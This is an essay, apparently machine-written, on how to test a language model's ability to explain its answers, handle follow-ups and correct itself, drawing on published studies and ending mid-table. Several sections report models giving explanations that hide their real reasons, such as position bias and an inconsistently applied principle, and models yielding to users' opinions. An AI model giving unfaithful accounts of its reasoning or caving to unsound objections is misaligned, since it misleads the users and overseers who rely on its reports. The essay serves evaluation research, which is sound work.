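# Measuring a language model's ability to discuss a subject and correct itself

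## What would a conversation test that an exam does not?

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue a piece of writing, then trained further to answer questions and hold a conversation. Researchers compare such models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the replies. Very often, each task is a single question that the model answers once. But users often continue the conversation by asking why, objecting, or pointing out a mistake. How well a model handles this is separate from how often its first answer is right, and an exam that a model took in 2023 shows the difference fairly clearly.

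In April of that year, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the 2019 final from an honours undergraduate course in quantum information. Justin Yirka, the course's head teaching assistant, marked its answers as he would a student's. Aaronson reported in *GPT-4 gets a B on my quantum computing final exam!* that GPT-4 scored 69 out of 100. The students had averaged 74.4, though many of the weaker ones had dropped the course before the final.

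The exam began with twenty true-or-false questions, of which GPT-4 got seventeen right. One concerned the CHSH game, in which two players who cannot communicate try to coordinate their replies to a referee. The question stated that players using only classical strategies win at most three quarters of the time. GPT-4 correctly answered "True" but justified its answer with the no-cloning theorem, a different result about why an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. It received the point "even though the explanation is nonsense", according to the marking comment. Aaronson and Yirka graded only the final true or false in this part of the exam, as they did for the students.

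A later question was, in effect, to find the smallest exponent at which a power of 2 leaves remainder 1 on division by 105. GPT-4 wrote that 2⁶ leaves 64, 2¹² leaves 16 and 2²⁴ leaves 1, and concluded that the exponent was 24. The right exponent is 12. GPT-4's remainders are inconsistent, since 2¹² is the square of 2⁶, and 64 × 64 is 4,096, which is 39 × 105 with 1 left over. Even if 2¹² did leave 16, 2²⁴ would leave 46. Yirka gave the written answer one point out of two, and GPT-4 carried the wrong exponent into the next two parts. In a conversation, an examiner could have asked GPT-4 for the square of 64 to see whether it would find the mistake, which the written exam did not test.

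Aaronson then held a very short conversation with GPT-4. At Yirka's suggestion, Aaronson showed it one problem, its own answers and the marking comments, and asked whether it wanted to argue for a higher grade. GPT-4 immediately requested one more point on each of three parts. It also conceded errors, but only ones that the marking comments had already named, so the exchange is no evidence that it could find an error by itself. The exchange isn't good evidence of stubbornness either, since Aaronson's question invited an appeal.

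Aaronson's *The QMA Singularity* describes a more productive exchange from September 2025, in which Aaronson asked GPT-5-Thinking for help with a proof. Aaronson and a co-author, Freek Witteveen, had a large matrix that varied with a parameter, and they needed to show that its largest eigenvalue could not stay extremely close to 1. (The eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions.) After five minutes the model gave a confident answer that Aaronson recognized as wrong. Aaronson explained the error, and the next attempt was better. Within half an hour of such exchanges, the model had suggested a function that adds up 1/(1 − λ) over all the eigenvalues λ, and so becomes very large when any of them is close to 1. Aaronson and Witteveen checked without AI that this worked. An exam would have scored only the model's first answer, which was wrong.

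Readers who commented on that post reported both good and bad results from correcting a model. Geoffrey Irving told GPT-5 about a conceptual error in a derivation, and it then solved the problem correctly. Sam Hopkins described similar exchanges that went on for several rounds and ended in arguments with hidden bugs that took a long time to find. These are anecdotes, and nobody counted the failures, so we can't tell from them how often a correction helps.

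Models have become much better at giving single answers. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports that law professors at the University of Maryland gave OpenAI's o3 their finals in spring 2025 and graded it on the students' curve. Its grades ranged from A+ to B. In May 2026 Aaronson reported in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that an internal OpenAI model had refuted a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, apparently from a single prompt. Since a model can reach a very hard result without any discussion, a conversation test has to measure something other than the ability to solve harder problems. One candidate is whether the model pushes back on claims and is right when it does. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (August 2026), Aaronson says that GPT-5.6 Pro does push back in personal conversations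 and is usually correct, but this is one user's judgement, with no answer key to check it against.

Using conversation to test whether an answer reflects understanding is a much older idea than language models. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described the viva voce, or oral examination, as the usual way to find out whether someone understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an examiner questioning a machine about a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then brings up Christmas, a pleasant winter's day, and the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Each follow-up question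 depends on the previous reply, so memorised answers would soon run out. Turing was arguing about whether machines can think, but the method is useful even if that question remains unsettled.

Some evidence from medical schools suggests that oral exams measure something that other exams miss. Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues (2026), in *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam*, reviewed 102 studies and found correlations of 0.10 to 0.74 between oral exams and practical exams in which students perform standard clinical tasks. A correlation could be low because discussing a subject is partly a separate skill, but it could also be low because examiners marked inconsistently, so I would not rely heavily on these figures.

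### Five parts of the ability

A conversation can test a model's skill at *explaining an answer*. For example, a user might ask what happens to the water level in a glass when a floating ice cube melts, and the model correctly answers that it stays the same. The user then asks why. The model replies that a floating cube displaces its own weight of water and melts into exactly that much water, so the meltwater fills the space the cube took up below the surface.

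*Handling follow-up questions* means applying an explanation to a case it did not mention. Suppose a model has explained why the water level in a glass of fresh water stays the same when a floating ice cube melts, and the user asks whether this is also true in salt water. It isn't, because salt water is denser, so the floating cube displaces a smaller volume than the fresh water it becomes, and the level rises slightly. A model with only a stock paragraph about ice cubes might well repeat it here.

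Next the user describes a floating ice cube with a pebble frozen inside, and the model wrongly says that the water level will again stay the same when the ice melts. The user asks the model to look over its answers once more, without hinting at which answer is wrong or whether any is. The model then *finds its own error*. It explains that the pebble displaced its own weight of water while the ice carried it, but displaces only its own volume on the bottom of the glass, which is less, so the level falls.

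The model then remarks that melting polar ice can hardly affect the sea. The user objects that the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica mostly rest on land, so their meltwater adds water to the sea. *Using a sound correction* means withdrawing the remark about the ice sheets while keeping the answer about the glass. The user next argues that ice takes up more room than water, so the level in the glass must drop as the cube melts. Ice does take up more room, but the level doesn't drop, because the extra volume is exactly the part of the cube above the surface. *Resisting an unsound correction* means keeping the answer and, ideally, explaining where the argument fails.

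Measuring one of these abilities doesn't establish the rest. This is easiest to show with the last two, accepting sound objections and rejecting unsound ones. On a test with ten objections of each kind, a model that always gives way would handle all the sound objections correctly and none of the unsound ones, while a model that never gives way would do the reverse. Both would score ten out of twenty, so the overall score wouldn't distinguish them. A test with only sound objections would give the first model full marks.

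A model can also be good at using corrections but fail to notice its own mistakes, because a good correction supplies much of what the model would otherwise have to work out. Aaronson told GPT-5 that its answer was wrong and how one could tell, so the model had only to produce something better. Conversely, a model could catch its own arithmetic slips but mishandle the point about Greenland, where it has to weigh a fact that someone else has supplied.

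GPT-4's answer on the CHSH game shows that a model can give a right answer with a worthless explanation. A model that explains its answer fluently may also abandon it when the user objects, and after the last objection it could explain just as fluently why the water level drops.

The five skills may not differ much in practice. In the example, a model that knows more physics would probably do better on all of them, and it is an open question whether they form one ability. The cautious course is to score each skill separately, as *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) recommends for any benchmark whose target has several components. Of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in the paper, 61.2% defined their target as a composite of this kind. The list of skills also leaves out conversational repair, which means signalling and fixing trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding.

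### The basic terms of testing

A turn is one message by one speaker. A single-turn test has one question and one answer, like each item of Aaronson's exam, and a multi-turn test has more turns, like the conversation about ice.

Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the stored one. Exact matching was the most common metric in their review. Of the benchmarks they covered, 81.3% used it at least in part, and 40.7% used nothing else. It suits answers such as "12" or "True", but it is of little use for the pebble example, where a good explanation could take many forms.

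A human or a model judge must then grade the reply. A model judge is a language model that grades another model's replies, and 17.1% of the benchmarks in the review used one at least in part. Testers can narrow the grader's task with a checklist of yes-or-no criteria. For the ice conversation, one criterion might be whether the reply states that the sunken pebble displaces only its own volume, and another might be whether the model left its answer about the glass unchanged after the correction about Greenland.

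A multi-turn test also needs a person, a fixed script of messages, or a simulated user to play the human side. A simulated user is a language model with instructions such as "object that ice takes up more room than water, and offer no other argument". The script is the simplest option, but it cannot react to the model's answers. If the model had been right about the pebble the first time, the scripted request to look over its answers would not have tested whether it could find an error.

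Validity is, roughly, whether a score reflects the ability it is named after. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), issued by the American Psychological Association and two other bodies, define it more carefully as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. A test may therefore support one claim but not another. A test can fall short by leaving out part of the ability, as when a test of responding to objections contains only sound objections. It can also measure something extra. If the ice conversation were used as a measure of conversational skill, a model could lose marks simply for not knowing where Greenland's ice sits.

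A test is reliable if repeating it or changing the grader gives about the same score. The grading of Aaronson's exam is a small example of unreliability. Yirka awarded one calculation five points out of five, but Aaronson lowered this to one after readers of the blog pointed out a mistake. The resulting matrix broke a basic rule that its diagonal entries must add up to 1; they added up to 4/3. The change reduced the total from 73 to 69. Repeating a question could also change the result. GPT-4's first description of a quantum circuit, which was the one that counted, earned one point out of five. When Aaronson varied the instructions, one version produced an explanation that was correct apart from a minor error.

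Testers can seldom give a person the same exam many times, as the APA *Standards* note, so they have to estimate indirectly how much the person's score would vary between attempts. A model can take the same test a hundred times with no memory of earlier attempts. Yet only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

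A test can be highly reliable without being valid. Any two graders with the answer key would give GPT-4 its point for the CHSH question every time, but we would learn nothing about its explanation from their agreement. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, says that a benchmark can give the same score each time while leaving out much of what it is supposed to measure. In practice, there is often a trade-off between reliability and validity. According to the APA *Standards*, tests that rely on ratings of long answers tend to be less reliable than multiple-choice tests, but they can sometimes measure the ability more directly.

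Oral exams are hard to score consistently. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues report agreement between examiners of 0.47 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement, even for structured exams, which use prepared questions and scoring guides. Better scoring guides can only partly fix this, because follow-up questions also vary. *AAPM WGTEACH Report 366*, a 2025 guide to teaching medical physics, notes that they depend on both the examiner and what the candidate has just said, so two candidates who start from the same question may soon be answering different ones.

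## How can a test score a model's explanation of its own answer?

Suppose a model explains why a melting ice cube leaves the water level in a glass unchanged. A tester can check whether the explanation is true and whether the model can apply it to another case, such as ice floating in salt water. A true and usable explanation may still not describe how the model arrives at its answers. The model may have seen the puzzle many times in training and answered from memory. The explanation would still be correct, but it wouldn't help anyone predict how the model will answer a reworded puzzle.

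Conversely, a model might give a false explanation, such as that ice and water have the same density, and then answer every question about ice as if it were true. A person who had read the explanation could predict the model's mistakes very well.

The most familiar of these jobs is checking whether an explanation is true. A grader compares the explanation with what people know about the subject, as the marker of Aaronson's exam did with GPT-4's nonsensical justification of its CHSH answer. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) found similar cases in *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, where GPT-4o questioned other models about competition maths problems. GPT-3.5 gave a right final answer with errors in the working on 3% of the problems, which is a considerable part of its right answers, since it solved fewer than a fifth of the problems.

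### Can the model use what it explained?

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models fail to use a concept they can define. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. In its opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, where the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in this scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and when asked about those words, it correctly said that they didn't rhyme.

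The experiment rests on a formal argument about exams. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks each text relevant to the concept, such as a definition or example of a haiku, as valid (1) or invalid (0). Only one interpretation, f*, is correct. People misunderstand concepts in fairly few ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner can expose the mistake with a question or two. Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone set as a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if their f matches f*. A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly but its f still differs from f* somewhere else. If models can have Potemkin understanding, a test based on human mistakes may not suit them.

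The researchers used a single question as their keystone, a request to define the concept. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They graded the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2%.

Each model then had to use the same concepts in three ways. In classification, it judged whether an example was a true instance of the concept. In generation, it produced an instance that met certain constraints, such as a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy. In editing, it changed a text so that it became, or stopped being, an instance, for example by filling in the missing part of a haiku. The researchers wrote some of the literary examples and took others from poetry competitions held after the models' training had ended. Economics PhD students wrote the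 games, and behavioural scientists labelled forty Reddit posts for psychological biases.

The study's main measure, the potemkin rate, is the share of wrong answers on questions about using a concept, counting only concepts that the model defined correctly. Other concepts are excluded so that simply not knowing a concept doesn't add to the rate. Suppose a model defines 30 of the 32 concepts correctly and then gets ten classification questions on each. Only the 300 questions on those 30 concepts count, and if the model answers 75 of them wrong, the rate is 25%.

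For classification, though, the printed rate is twice that number, so that a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions, and is wrong half the time, scores 1. The printed rate for classification was 0.55 across all models, so about 28% of the answers were wrong. The rates for generation and editing were not doubled, and the models failed on 40% of the questions in each. Individual models ranged from 23% (Claude 3.5) to 62% (Qwen2-VL) on generation. But each model produced only one text per concept, and the standard errors are eight or nine percentage points. Most of the ranking between models could therefore be chance, although the overall failure rate is much more reliable.

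A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, makes several objections. The most serious is that a correct definition, which the study uses as its keystone, doesn't prove understanding even in people, because students also memorise definitions for exams without being able to apply them. The post also objects that the study has no human baseline and that doubling the figures makes the errors look bigger. However, it overcorrects by halving the figures for all three tasks, when only the classification figures had been doubled. Even with the halved figures, the post's author doubts that people would fail as often and accepts the result as some evidence that models generalise badly.

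Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this. In a supplementary analysis, they made the keystone harder to pass by requiring a model to define the concept and correctly classify several examples before its other answers counted. Performance on ten further questions improved only modestly. To answer the worry that people would fail too, they published examples of errors that, in their view, no one who understood the concept would make. This is weaker evidence than testing a group of people on the same questions. A human baseline also wouldn't fully settle whether the questions measure understanding of the concept. Writing a haiku requires counting syllables as well as knowing what a haiku is, so some failures may come from miscounting.

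One follow-up analysis needs no outside definition of success. The researchers asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a fresh query whether its text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, in fewer than 2%. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, was nearly as consistent. Yet it failed on 52% of the editing questions, as many as any other model, so a model can be consistent and still use a concept badly.

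An automated version of the test extends this idea to other subjects. A model that has answered a benchmark question correctly writes five related questions, answers them, and then grades its own answers. It also writes slightly wrong answers on purpose, which it should mark as wrong. Otherwise, a model that approved every answer would get a perfect score. In 31% of cases, the model rejected an answer it had meant to be right or approved one it had meant to be wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because each such case implies a mistake in either the answer or the grade, while an unintended wrong answer that the model approves isn't counted. A tester should still read the cases to see whether the answer or the grade was wrong. In one example, Claude correctly said that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question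 in which your father's grandfather and someone else's mother's grandfather were brothers, correctly answered that the two of you are third cousins, and then graded this answer as wrong.

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and apparently nobody has published a rerun on newer ones. Models have improved so much since then that 40% is not a reliable estimate of the current failure rate. The design is still useful because it needs only a definition, a set of applications and a rule that the applications count only if the definition was right.

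### Follow-up questions in an interview

The questions in the Potemkin study did not depend on the definition a model had given. A human examiner would more often ask about something in the reply. Kim and colleagues tried to reproduce this with GPT-4o as the interviewer. It rewrites a question from an existing benchmark, poses it to the model being tested, gives feedback if the answer is wrong, and then asks a follow-up question.

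The follow-up question depends on the task. After a factual question, the interviewer asks for something the reply left out. After a maths problem, it asks for the rationale ("How did you determine Jasmine's rate of water consumption per mile?") or tries to find out why the model failed. In instruction-following tasks, it can also change a condition of the problem. In one example, after the model has worked out how many brothers David has, the interviewer asks how many he would have if each of his sisters had two brothers.

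Kim and colleagues report follow-up accuracy separately for starting questions the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. A made-up example shows why this is necessary. Two models each answer 90% of follow-ups correctly after a correct starting answer and 30% after a wrong one, but one solves 90 of 100 starting problems and the other solves 50. With one follow-up per problem, their overall follow-up scores are 84% and 60%. The whole difference comes from the starting problems, which the test had already scored.

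On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the two figures were far apart for every model:

| Model | Follow-up accuracy, starting problem solved | Follow-up accuracy, starting problem failed | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-Math | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
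| Qwen2.5-Math | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o fails fewer problems than GPT-3.5, and the ones it fails are probably the hardest, so the two models were answering follow-ups about different problems. Their scores therefore don't show that GPT-3.5 is better at discussing its failures. A fairer comparison would use only problems that both models failed. The scores for failed problems also rest on less evidence. If the overall score is a plain average, only about 7% of GPT-4o's follow-ups came after a failure. The gap between scores after a success and after a failure also depends on the problem set. On MINT, another set of reasoning problems, GPT-4o scored 0.96 after a success and 0.82 after a failure.

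The score of 0.99 is compatible with the high failure rates in the Potemkin study because the questions were of different kinds. On the maths problems, the interviewer mostly asked for the rationale, and a model that has just solved a problem can usually restate its working. The question about David's brothers is closer to those in the Potemkin study because the model has to apply its reasoning to a new case. A test of whether a model can use its explanations should consist mostly of questions like that one.

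Rewriting the starting question also matters, because a model could have memorised a solution together with its explanation. Kim and colleagues trained two small models on the MATH test questions in various ways. One of them, OLMoE, then averaged 0.69 on the original questions and 0.12 on the rewritten ones. Versions not trained on the test questions scored 0.08 and 0.05.

When follow-up questions depend on the model's replies, as in an oral exam, each model takes a slightly different test. Kim and colleagues compared their interviews with MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 tasks that each have a fixed second question. In MT-Bench, 27 of the second questions depended on the model's first reply. On the same tasks, the interviewer asked GPT-4o 54 such questions but asked the weaker Qwen model 44, because Qwen's first replies were sometimes off the subject and left little to follow up. Fixed questions,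 however, may not fit the model's first reply. One asks the model to revise the second of its four proposed headlines, but DeepSeek's model had responded to the request for headlines with computer code.

### Does the explanation predict the model's behaviour?

An explanation is faithful if it matches the process by which the model actually reached its answer. Nobody can check this directly, because the true causes of an answer are usually unknown. But a faithful explanation should help people predict what the model will do next, and a tester can measure whether it does.

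Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this into a test of free-text explanations called counterfactual simulatability. In their standard example, a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. Someone who reads this would expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation has helped the reader predict the model's answer, even though the explanation is false. Related questions, such as the one about penguins, are the counterfactuals, and a reader who predicts the model's answers to them is simulating the model.

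Chen and colleagues score an explanation on precision and generality. Precision is the share of related questions that the model answers as an observer expected from the explanation. It counts only questions that the explanation settles. To prevent wild guesses, the researchers told observers to make a prediction only if the explanation implied an answer, using common sense to fill the gaps. Generality is the variety of these questions, calculated as 1 minus the average similarity between pairs. An explanation about all birds covers more varied questions than one about eagles.

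The ice cube example can illustrate these scores with invented numbers. A tester writes ten related yes-or-no questions, and an observer reads the model's explanation and predicts how the model will answer them. The observer can infer eight of the answers from the explanation, and seven of those predictions are correct, so precision is 7/8, or 87.5%. If pairs of those eight questions have an average similarity of 0.7, generality is 1 − 0.7, or 0.3. The observer guesses the other two answers and gets one right, making eight correct predictions out of ten.

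A second observer sees the original question and the model's answer, but no explanation, and predicts six out of ten. The explanation has therefore added 20 percentage points. Since the second observer made four mistakes in ten, the most that any explanation could have added is 40 points. Dividing one by the other gives a normalised gain of

(0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5,

so the explanation removed half of the errors. If the second observer had also predicted eight out of ten, precision would still have been 87.5%, but the gain would have been zero. A high precision may only mean that the model is easy to predict.

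Chen and colleagues did not measure this baseline, which limits what we can conclude from their results. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had an average precision of about 80%, where random guessing would give 50%. Their most useful result is that people's ratings of how correct and coherent an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (0.01 to 0.02), although different raters' scores correlated with one another at about 0.4. In one case, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork. This explanation sounds reasonable, but GPT-4 also said that pork belly isn't hard to find there.

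### Why the newer studies disagree

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used predictions made with and without the explanation, and introduced the normalised gain. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no decisions about cases described by a short list of features. A typical question gives a patient's age, sex, chest pain, cholesterol and other features, and asks whether the patient has heart disease. The related question is a real case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. Five other models made the predictions.

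Explanations from all 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. The gain was largest on questions about diabetes (43% on average) and smallest on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit (6%). A perfect score was impossible, because a model that sometimes answers the same question differently can't be fully predictable. For Qwen3-32B, which had a gain of 36%, the researchers estimated that the best possible predictor could have reached 78%.

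The study classed between 5% and 15% of the explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the related answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved and killed the men. A reader would see nothing wrong with the stated principle, and would have to ask the second question to discover that the model did not follow it consistently.

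*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also found that explanations improved the predictions of both people and models on StrategyQA. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted more answers correctly without explanations. On one set of questions, the weaker model began at 40.5%, below chance, probably because it could decline to guess. Part of its gain may therefore have come from explanations making it more willing to answer.

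Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) reported a much less favourable result in August, in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They collected odd behaviour from ordinary conversations with models and ran experiments to find its causes. In one conversation, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program with a function called randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the code returns 2 to 11. An investigating model edited the prompt and sampled 30 new replies to each version. The parameter names had evidently misled Gemma, since the error appeared in 26 of 30 replies with the original names but in only one when the parameters were called a and b.

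Each such experiment provides a question with a known answer, such as whether renaming the parameters would change the reply. The researchers counted an edit as making a difference if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if the change was at most 15 points. They then asked two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their behaviour. Five predictors of varying strength judged the effect of the edits with and without these explanations. The explanations did not improve the predictors' judgements for either model.

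Karvonen and colleagues also trained both models on tens of thousands of explanations from the investigations. The trained models' explanations were confident and specific, but often wrong. They helped weak predictors, but strong predictors did better when they relied on the conversation alone.

The researchers suggest that their results disagree with those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ, which seems plausible. A decision about heart disease depends on a few listed features. If a model explains that the patient's age was decisive, the predictor can use age to predict the model's answer for the next patient. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour because it was unexpected, and almost anything in a long prompt could have caused it. A model can't report that parameter names misled it if it hasn't detected their effect.

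The baselines also differ. In the heart disease task, a predictor without the explanation has only the description of the patient and a yes-or-no answer. Karvonen's predictors had the whole conversation, including the model's full reply, which may already contain much of what an explanation would add. Their position is closer to that of a user who asks a chatbot "why?" after reading a long answer.

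The strength of the predictors probably matters less. Mayne and colleagues used small and medium-sized models, and they note that better ones might start from a higher baseline or gain more from an explanation. But the untrained explanations in Karvonen's study didn't help weak predictors either. The choice of models also can't explain the difference, because Mayne and colleagues found gains throughout the Qwen 3 family, which includes Qwen3-8B. Neither team ran the other's tasks, so it is still unclear how much of the difference is due to the material and how much to the baseline.

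### Whose reason is it?

Even a large gain in prediction doesn't prove that a model has reported its own reasons, because its explanation might simply contain information about the task that would help to predict any competent model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude models, so about nine tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the inner workings of the one it was explaining. The models' own explanations were still better in all five families, which the researchers take as evidence of some self-knowledge.

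Step-by-step reasoning, which a model writes before its answer, shows the same pattern. In a second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested three small models on pairs of questions about the same Wikipedia passage. Seeing the reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 points for explanations written after the answer. Llama's reasoning raised it by 24 points for predictions about Llama, and still by 18 points on average for predictions about the other two models. In one published example, the model wrote in its reasoning that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the next question was when that office was founded, so the predictor needed no insight into the model to get this right. Hong and Roth had found no clear difference between the two kinds of explanation on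 StrategyQA, where the questions don't share a passage.

A tester should therefore include two comparisons, one with no explanation and one with another model's explanation of the same answer. Only the gain over the other model's explanation can count as the model's knowledge of itself. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, this was 2 to 4 percentage points of normalised gain, compared with a headline figure of up to 37%.

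Written reasoning can also leave out the main cause of an answer while containing nothing false. Karvonen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched on, a list of 14 television shows and asked it to choose two for a short story. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time and reasoned that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 replies. The show really was a hit, so a grader who checked the stated reason against the facts would have accepted it.

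A simpler way to test self-knowledge is to ask the model whether a change to the prompt would have changed its answer, instead of requesting a free-text explanation. Karvonen and colleagues did this with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The user added an opinion, and the model's verdict agreed with it. The opinion had swayed the model in half of the cases, and in the rest the model would have given the same verdict without it. When asked whether removing the opinion would change its answer, the untrained Qwen3-8B always answered yes and Qwen3.5-397B always answered no, so each was right half of the time.

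Training on the results of earlier experiments greatly improved the smaller model, which then answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model still answered yes in only 11% of the cases where it should have.

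## How is self-correction measured, with and without help?

A model that gets an answer wrong may still be useful if it can correct the mistake when asked to look again. One way to test this is to ask a model to revise its answers to a set of questions and compare its accuracy before and after. Revision also makes some right answers wrong, so the change in accuracy combines gains and losses. The error correction rate is the share of wrong answers that become right in a round of revision, and the error introduction rate is the share of right answers that become wrong.

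Let A be the accuracy before revision. A share A of the answers is right, and these stay right unless the model spoils them. The remaining share, 1 − A, is wrong, and the model repairs some of these. After one round, the accuracy is therefore

A × (1 − error introduction rate) + (1 − A) × (error correction rate).

This is higher than A only if the model repairs more answers than it spoils, which means that

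error correction rate / error introduction rate > A / (1 − A).

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, recommend letting a model revise its work only when it meets this condition.

Suppose two models each repair 10% of their wrong answers and spoil 2% of their right ones. One starts with 900 right answers out of 1,000. It spoils 18 and repairs 10, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 89.2%. The other starts with 600 right answers, spoils 12 and repairs 40, so its accuracy rises from 60% to 62.8%. Accuracy rises only if the repair rate divided by the spoiling rate is greater than the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. The rates give a ratio of 5 for both models, but the threshold is 9 at 90% accuracy and 1.5 at 60%. If the rates stayed the same in every round, both models would end up near 83.3%, where they would repair as many answers as they spoil.

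The two models are equally good at correcting themselves, but a tester who looked only at the net gain would conclude that the weaker one is better. The effect is severe for strong models. At 95% accuracy the threshold is 19, so a model that spoils more than one in nineteen of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one, as *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out.

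The net change also doesn't show how many answers a model fixed or spoiled. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 had 191 of 200 school maths problems right before revising its answers and 183 afterwards. Reitich shows that GPT-4 might have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or fixed all nine and spoiled seventeen. Its correction rate could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%. To calculate how often a model fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones, a tester has to record whether each answer was right before and after revision.

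A model can have a high correction rate without finding its mistakes. If it has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and starts over when asked to revise, it will turn about half of its wrong answers into right ones and half of its right answers into wrong ones without noticing any errors. A useful control is to have the model answer the same questions again without seeing its first answers. Only a higher correction rate or a lower introduction rate than in this control suggests that the model learned something from reading its own work.

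The rates also depend on what the model sees while revising. Reitich gave 500 arithmetic problems to two small models, then had each solve them again after reading the other's worked solutions. Llama 3.2, the stronger of the two, corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but got 114 of its 419 right ones wrong the second time. Mistral corrected 263 of 327 and got 10 of 173 wrong. In a programming task, Llama revised 357 programs that already worked and broke 28 of them. When the prompt also contained material written by Mistral, it broke 100. A correction rate therefore describes a model in a particular set-up, so a benchmark has to use the same set-up for every model.

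### Can models correct themselves unaided?

The debate began with two papers from 2023. Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer, and reported that this improved its work. Huang and colleagues replied, based partly on the GPT-4 result above, that models could not yet correct their own reasoning. They also ran a version in which GPT-4 revised only the answers that the answer key marked wrong. Its score rose from 191 to 195, so it corrected four of the nine wrong answers. Telling a model which answers are wrong is a form of help, so a test that does this does not measure unaided self-correction.

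*Self-Contrast* (2024) counted each type of change separately on problems of the same kind. Reflection corrected 48 wrong answers, left 269 wrong, and made 52 right ones wrong, so it corrected 15% of the wrong answers and had a net effect close to zero. A survey from the same year, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, found no consensus on when models can correct themselves. Researchers had used "self-correction" for anything from a model rereading its answer to a model receiving outside feedback.

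*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents CorrectBench, a benchmark that compares eleven correction methods on seven sets of questions about general knowledge, science, maths and programming. In one of these methods, Reflexion, a model writes notes on what went wrong and tries again. Without tools, Reflexion lowered the models' average accuracy on school maths problems from 86.5% to 67.6%, but with tools such as web search, it raised accuracy to 89.9%.

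Tie and colleagues also measured both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One method was CoVe, in which a model writes questions to check its draft, answers them, and then revises. The last column below shows the formula's result for these rates and the model's reported starting accuracy.

| Questions | Starting accuracy | Error correction rate | Error introduction rate | Implied accuracy after revision |
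| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
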